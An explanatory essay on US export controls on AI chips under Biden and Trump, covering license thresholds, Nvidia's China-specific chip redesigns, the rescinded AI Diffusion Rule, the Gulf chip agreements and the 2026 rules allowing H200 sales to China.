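# US export controls on AI chips from Biden to Trump: what continued and what changed

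## The Biden controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before they sell the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI) to China and some other countries. Developers use these processors to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, rewrote them a year later and added to them in December 2024. The Trump administration inherited the system in January 2025 and has been changing it since. How much of the Biden system remains depends on which chips need a license, which buyers need one, and how officials treat applications.

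### Licenses and review policies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which describe controlled goods in technical terms and specify the destinations for which a seller needs a license. A license allows the seller to ship specific goods to a specific buyer.

The outcome of a license application depends mostly on the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, when the first rule came out, concluded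 that for AI chips the rule was legally a license requirement but in practice a ban. An administration can therefore reopen the trade by changing the presumption, without changing the list of controlled chips.

BIS can also act fast. Federal agencies normally propose a rule, collect comments and then issue it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts BIS from that process, so it issued the chip rules as "interim final rules", which bind companies at once or within weeks and invite comments afterward. Companies complained, and in the preamble to its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered that a six-month delay the year before would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. That is a good argument for tightening controls quickly, but the exemption also covers loosening them, so a later administration can undo a rule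 just as quickly.

### October 2022: computing power and bandwidth together

The Biden administration gave two slightly different accounts of its aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), concentrates on military and police uses. It says that China's armed forces use advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to speed up decisions in battle, and that its authorities use AI to track citizens. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) describes a broader aim. In it, Kendler, who oversaw export rules at BIS, repeated national security adviser Jake Sullivan's position that the United States should stop settling for a "relative" advantage in such technologies and seek "as large of a lead as possible".

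The rule covered every buyer in China, civilian or military, which fits the broader aim better. BIS justified this by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. Narrower controls had also failed before. According to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel in 2015 from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university that built supercomputers, but the university kept building them with the same processors, which it got through shell companies.

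A chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions.
- Its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips typically run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

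The bandwidth condition separated data-center chips from other chips. Training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a graphics card in a games console works mostly alone. BIS therefore did not restrict powerful chips with low bandwidth.

Most of the controlled chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan. BIS therefore controlled them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product (Faegre Drinker, 2024). Every advanced chip plant depends on US tools, so the license requirement applied to any company in the world that might have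 taken Nvidia's place. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the first Trump administration had already used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei.

BIS applied another version of the rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, its list of parties that sellers need a license to supply with specified goods. It also restricted the equipment Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips, since a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can make them.

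In November 2022, within weeks of the chip test's introduction, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a chip called the A800 in China in place of its A100. Reuters' *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* reported that the A800 moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia did not reduce the computing power. Because a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, lowering the transfer speed was enough to make the A800 lawful to sell to anyone in China whom BIS had not otherwise restricted. Nvidia later did the same with its next flagship, the H100, and called the result the H800.

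### October 2023: density, more countries and the headquarters test

A year later BIS conceded that chips just outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those inside. It dropped the bandwidth condition and rebuilt the test on two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is the 2022 score for computing power with a tidier definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

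MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

The new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimeters (counting only circuitry made with modern manufacturing processes). BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. If a company split a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of 2,000, well under 4,800, but its performance density would still be 7.5.

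For data-center chips the limits came in two classes:

- **Upper class:** a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Lower class:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Selling upper-class chips to China required a license, with a presumption of denial. For lower-class chips, a seller could instead notify BIS, which had 25 days to object. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt from the controls if their TPP was below 4,800. Otherwise, sellers could use the same notification process.

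BIS was worried about chips reaching China through third countries, so it also extended the license requirement to destinations in three of its country groups: those that raise national security concerns, those that raise missile-proliferation concerns, and those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). It exempted close allies in these groups. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar came under the chip controls because they were in the missile group. BIS set a presumption of approval for the Gulf states and other destinations outside D:5 and Macau, so the requirement served more to monitor the trade than to stop it.

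The headquarters test was the one exception. If the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the seller needed a license anywhere in the world, including in allied countries, and faced a presumption of denial. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers abroad.

The headquarters test depended on who received the chips. It covered a Chinese company that built a data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent out computing time to Chinese customers, because those customers never received the chips. BIS knew about this possibility in 2023 and asked cloud providers for comments on how to regulate it, but the October rule did not restrict these rentals.

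### Working through the A100, H100 and H20

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, another chip for the Chinese market. Its specifications show how closely a chip designer can approach a published limit.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. (The rules ignore the doubled figures that manufacturers quote for data with many zeros.) The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. The H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. It measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4. The H20 reportedly reaches 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the computing capacity switched off, so its density is 2,368 / 814,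 or 2.9.

| Chip | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | License for China under 2022 rule | License for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The A100 exactly meets the 2022 bandwidth limit and exceeds the computing power limit by 4 percent, which suggests that BIS set the limits with that chip in mind. The H20 is far from the upper class of 2023 and narrowly avoids the lower class, which a chip can enter in two ways. At the H20's density of 2.9, the first requires a TPP of 2,400, and the chip is 32 points short. Its TPP is high enough for the second, but that also requires a density of 3.2. The H20's density is low because its die is large for its computing power. A compact chip with the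 same TPP and the H100's density would measure about 122 square millimeters and fall into the upper class, so the test could restrict an efficient design more tightly than a wasteful one with the same computing power.

On TPP the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's power, which makes it a poor chip for training. Running a finished model is a different job. To produce each word or word fragment, the processor has to read the model's stored parameters out of memory, and for a single user the speed of that reading usually sets the pace. The H20 reads memory at about 4 terabytes per second, the H100 at 3.35. Take a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes. Reading them all once per fragment, the H20 could produce at most about 57 fragments per second and the H100 about 48. (Serving many users at once, or digesting a long prompt, shifts the burden back to computing power, and there the H100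 wins easily.)

Neither rule restricted memory bandwidth. The 2022 test expressly excluded traffic between a processor and its working memory, and the 2023 test dropped bandwidth of every kind. The H20 could therefore also have the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second between chips. It could be exported without a license until the Trump administration began requiring one in April 2025.

### December 2024: memory, equipment and the Entity List

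BIS did turn to memory in the last weeks of the Biden administration, though with a different target. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies made nearly all of it in 2023. SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and the American firm Micron 9 percent, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Huawei bought from Samsung for its own AI chips. Cutting off that supply was a way to hold back Chinese processors that limits on Nvidia's exports could not affect.

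The December rule measured memory by its bandwidth per square millimeter. According to CSIS, the effective ban started above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. That blocked every generation after HBM2, which dates from 2016. HBM2 could still go to China, with conditions on who used it and for what. The headquarters test applied here too, and the foreign direct product rule extended the control to the two South Korean makers. But the control covered only memory sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor followed the processor's classification, so Samsung could not sell advanced stacks to Huawei, while Nvidia could still sell H20s containing 96 gigabytes of advanced memory.

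The same package added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, because US toolmakers had been expanding production overseas and selling to China from there. A machine made abroad could now fall under US control if it contained a single chip made with US equipment, which in 2024 meant practically any machine. One rule applied to advanced tools bound for any D:5 country, and the other covered a longer list of tools but only for particular companies. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea or Taiwan. CSIS interprets the exemptions as an incentive for governments to adopt matching controls.

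According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), BIS also put controls on 24 types of equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List. It applied the company-specific equipment rule to nine of the new names and seven existing ones. Most of the additions were Chinese, including manufacturers with ties to Huawei and investment firms that had financed chipmaking.

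### Redesigned chips, stockpiles and smuggling

Critics of the controls argued that chip designers know exactly where to stop when a threshold is published. The A800, the H800 and the H20 are good evidence for this. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the A800 was on sale for about a year before BIS controlled it, and BIS had still not controlled the H20 when Biden left office.

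Delay also gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. CSIS reports significant stockpiling in China between the 2022 and 2023 rules, and Chinese factories had been buying chipmaking equipment far beyond their immediate needs even before October 2022. The same analysis cites investigations that found single smuggling orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. These orders show smuggling on a commercial scale, but without a total they don't establish what share of China's computing power came in illegally. Enforcement was limited. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports and relies on sellers to check their own customers.

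Critics also objected that Chinese chip designers would gain Nvidia's customers in China, and with them the revenue to catch up. The administration's answer was to restrict manufacturing equipment at the same time. That answer became less convincing in September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well past the 14-to-16-nanometer level at which the controls were supposed to hold China. SMIC made the processor with older machines by printing each layer in several passes.

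Defenders replied that BIS learned from each workaround and closed it. The 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as foreign subsidiaries. In 2024 BIS targeted the tools for multi-pass printing. It also responded to a specific SMIC site, where an overhead track carried wafers between an advanced plant and an unrestricted one, by making such physical connections a warning sign that sellers must resolve. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making special versions for China, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia still made another chip for China, the H20.

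The reply is right about the particular gaps but weaker as a defense of the method, since every revision published a new limit that chips could be designed around. It is less clear whether the H20 was a gap at all. CSIS lists protecting US companies' revenue, through continued sales of less advanced chips, as one of the controls' purposes. On that view, a chip with 15 percent of the H100's computing power is roughly what the policy was meant to allow. Someone who wants the largest possible lead in AI, and who counts running models as well as training them, would consider it a gap. The Biden administration left office without resolving this. Its final effort, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, dealt with the rest of the world by requiring licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere.

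## The AI Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal and the Gulf agreements

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. Earlier rules tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China, while this one dealt with large numbers of chips everywhere else. A company with enough chips could train a leading AI model in a country where someone might steal it, or could resell the chips to Chinese buyers.

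### A worldwide license and three tiers

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official name, a seller needed a license to send an upper-class chip (as the 2023 rule defined it) to any country in the world. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match. The difficulty of getting the chips depended on the country, and the rule in effect created three tiers:

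- **First tier:** the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies headquartered and located there could generally buy without a license. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- **Middle tier:** nearly everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states.
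- **Third tier:** Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where the existing presumption of denial continued.

Most of the rule's provisions concerned the middle tier of countries. Buyers there could get the chips in three main ways, each capped in total processing performance (TPP). The last column shows each cap in H100s, at about 15,800 TPP per chip.

| Route | Ceiling in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
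|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, with a presumption of approval | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| "National validated end user" status | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would refuse further ordinary licenses. A government could double the quota by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

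Validated end users were data center operators that had passed a US government security review. BIS set their ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Operators headquartered in the first tier could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the third tier under a single authorization. They could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

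A separate exception let private companies outside the third tier receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, as long as the companies did not use the chips to train models. Without it, the worldwide requirement would have applied to every factory that assembles servers. The exception remained in effect after the rule's formal repeal in November 2026.

The rule also covered the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It set a presumption of denial for exports outside the first tier, on the grounds that a single theft could never be undone. First-tier companies could store their weights in most of the world if they followed required security measures,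 and customers abroad could use the models over the internet. The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less capable than the best published one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In the same week, BIS addressed a weakness in the chip test. TPP is a property of the finished product, so a contract manufacturer such as TSMC largely has to rely on the designer's figure. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, despite the 2020 ban on such sales.

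The foundry due diligence rule reversed the burden of proof by presuming that any logic chip made at 16 nanometers or below is a high-end data-center chip. A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list or has authorized status, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion). A factory can count transistors more easily than it can verify a customer's performance claims. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) adds that the rule introduced a customer vetting form and a list of approved packaging companies.

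The Trump administration kept this rule. In November 2026, it even removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Arguments over the Diffusion Rule

BIS argued that only a worldwide requirement would let it see where large clusters were being built and set conditions on them. It again cited Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries. It also presented the quotas as a benefit to buyers, who would know three years ahead how much they could buy.

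Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Oracle, which rents out computing power, predicted that it would give most of the world chip market to Chinese companies. Microsoft had more to gain from the universal authorization but still urged the Trump administration to abolish the middle-tier quotas, arguing that customers who could not count on American supply would turn to other suppliers. The European Commission objected to the restrictions on some EU members. The rule put 17 of the 27 EU countries in the middle tier, so it treated countries within the single market differently.

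Much of this dispute depended on whether foreign buyers could get AI chips elsewhere, and in 2025 they mostly could not. Jeffery Kessler, Trump's head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. His estimate undercuts Oracle's prediction for the near term. The objection about reliability is stronger over the long term, because governments plan data centers and power supplies over decades. The treatment of allies is also hard to defend on security grounds alone, since it isn't obvious why Poland needed a quota and Spain did not.

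### Withdrawal by press release

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that officials would not enforce it. The press release said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

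BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend processors could be violating US export controls, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips through violations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the guidance as saying outright that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation. BIS later softened its announcement to a warning about "the risks". Another document listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China. The third warned about American chips used to train models for Chinese companies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, foreign companies that trained models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes could be added to the Entity List even if they had broken no export rule.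 The threat did not extend to ordinary rentals of computing power to Chinese customers.

The administration was slow to replace the Diffusion Rule. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The packages still have to comply with export controls, so the program did not settle which countries needed licenses. BIS sent a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

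Meanwhile the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. In May 2026 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* said that the decision did not change the position of companies that exported under the older rules. Baker McKenzie's view is the better guide to what companies did, because BIS decides which companies to pursue. Still, companies shipping chips were relying on a press release that contradicted the published regulations.

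### The headquarters test in doubt

The press release accidentally caused a more serious problem. In 2023 BIS had written the headquarters test as a restriction on particular buyers. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for upper-class chips into its new worldwide license requirement, since a rule that covered every buyer would cover Chinese subsidiaries. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the headquarters test for those chips. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license but would still need one for lower-class chips, because BIS had left that part of the 2023 text in place.

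The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than a year to answer. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied to upper-class chips everywhere. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so BIS had never stopped enforcing it.

The guidance also allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie interprets this as relief for operators that had obtained chips contrary to the guidance, and notes that BIS did not define "bona fide". The concession suggests that BIS thought some operators had obtained chips this way, though BIS did not say how many.

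### The Gulf agreements

Trump toured the Gulf the same week BIS abandoned the rule. During the visit, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first big project there is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is building with American partners (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to align its technology protections with American ones and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to sell several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000, to Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign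 wealth fund.

The export licenses came after the agreements and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 chips, so the license covered at most 6 percent of its plan.

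Permissions and plans are much better documented than deliveries. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a further project of about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts. Hancock reports that it was to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of those megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia said that month that the conflict with Iran had not changed its plans in the region.

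Nvidia rates the GB300's processor at 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so 35,000 of these processors total 2.1 billion. That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's quota for an entire middle-tier country through 2027. But a national validated end user could have had that much by the second quarter of 2026, so the first licenses were close to what the rule would have allowed G42 if it had passed the security review. The full projects would be much larger. If Humain's 27,000 processors fill its 84 megawatts, a one-gigawatt cluster would hold about 320,000, or 19 billion TPP, compared with the rule's highest ceiling for a single national operator of about 5 billion.

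The Biden administration had also negotiated over chip exports to the Gulf. Its 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for Gulf buyers, but officials held up large orders because of G42's ties to China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security commitments negotiated with the US and UAE governments, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden years had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and that the Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Under Biden, an American company controlled the chips and G42 was its partner. The Trump administration kept that arrangement for Microsoft and also licensed G42 to buy chips for itself.

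### From licenses to an approved list

In July 2026 the administration went further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of the missile-proliferation group and into a group made up mostly of close allies. BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies.
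- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027. To keep the exemption after that without a new application, they must become US companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply to join. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not cap quantities. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor.

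BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Earlier licenses for G42 had been contentious, partly because it might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration could no longer have that debate internally. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the same risk of diversion. She also objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto company. Core42 argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen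 AI security*). Warren's objection to the crypto purchase does not show that any chips were diverted. The former official's point is more damaging, because officials would normally raise concerns about diversion when reviewing a license application, before the chips leave.

In the Gulf, bilateral deals replaced a general rule. At first, these deals depended entirely on the 2023 license requirement, which let the administration trade access to chips for investment and security promises without the Diffusion Rule. The administration had no such leverage over Poland or Brazil, because most buyers there needed no license once it dropped the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the administration might use new chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks.

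When the UAE moved from the missile group to the allied one, the 2023 license requirement stopped covering it. To keep requiring licenses there for upper-class chips, BIS based the July 2026 rule on the worldwide requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which it had announced 14 months earlier that it was rescinding. It enforced that requirement against buyers in the UAE who were not on the list. Saudi Arabia stayed in the missile group, so Humain still needs licenses under the 2023 requirement.

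## Chip sales to China from the H20 to the H200

Trump's first decision on AI chips for China tightened the Biden controls. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China or to any company headquartered there. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth. Officials said they worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule.

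Nvidia had few buyers for the H20 outside China. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

The ban lasted three months. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. The license requirement stayed in place, but officials changed how they would treat applications. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell China enough chips for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also said the decision was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

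### Fifteen percent of revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in return for export licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

Lawyers objected to the 15 percent payments because the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, so the money was neither a tax nor a fee. That answer is weak because the companies agreed only to get licenses. But the companies that pay are the most likely to have standing to sue, and they wanted the sales more than a refund of the 15 percent.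 The White House press secretary said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out whether the arrangement was legal.

Beijing's opposition to the H20 left little revenue for the US government to share. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

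### Chip controls in the trade talks

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in Beijing in 2023 that she would not negotiate over national security, but the Trump administration negotiated over export controls on chips and other items.

In September 2025 BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary could usually keep buying unless BIS listed it too. The rule added stakes together, so a firm 30 percent owned by one listed company and 25 percent by another would also be restricted. It would have affected thousands of Chinese firms and made it much harder to evade a listing by setting up a new subsidiary.

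China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. Under it, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, 2025, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls.

On December 8, less than six weeks after the meeting, Trump announced that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The U.S. government would receive 25 percent. AMD and Intel could have the same terms. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

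### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 2023 chip test, so the H200 still needs a license. But it moved applications for chips below two new limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if they met a list of conditions.

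A chip is within the limits if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The figures for individual chips that follow come from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| 2023 limit for the upper class, at any density | 4,800 | none |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
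| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| January 2026 limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Processor in Nvidia's GB300 | 60,000 | 8,000 |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has 6.7 times the H20's computing power and 3.3 times the 2023 limit. It is only modestly faster than the H20 at running a model for a single user, because memory speed limits that task. With the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, the H200 could produce about 69 fragments per second and the H20 about 57. But training can use most of the extra computing power, so Lutnick's argument that the H20 was too weak to matter much does not apply to the H200.

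To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet these conditions:

- **US sales first.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch.
- **Supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
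- **Testing.** An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States checks each shipment there before it leaves. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing.
- **Customer screening.** The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It describes the buyer's security and customer checks, and lists remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

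The 50 percent cap reverses an incentive in the Biden rules to design chips only for China. Such a chip, as the H20 was, has no American sales, so its cap would be zero. But if Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China.

The supply condition is hard to meet if BIS takes it literally. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so when its factories are full, a wafer used for H200s for China could have become Blackwell chips for an American buyer. Screening is hard to check because the exporter gets much of its information from the Chinese buyer, and BIS would have to verify that information inside China. Another condition bars customers who rent the chips from giving the weights of models they train to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing those weights,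 though many Chinese developers routinely publish theirs.

The rule applies only to buyers located in China and Macau. A company headquartered there that wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia or Japan still faces a presumption of denial under the headquarters test. So Tencent can get an H200 more easily in Shenzhen than in Tokyo, although American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a chip in Tokyo.

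### How a tariff collects the 25 percent

The January rule does not mention the payment, but it in effect requires the chips to pass through the United States. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory tests must take place there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment directly from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial.

On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips that includes the H200. He exempted chips for American data centers and most other domestic uses, so the tariff applies mainly to chips that enter the country on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes routing the chips through the United States as a way for the government to collect its share.

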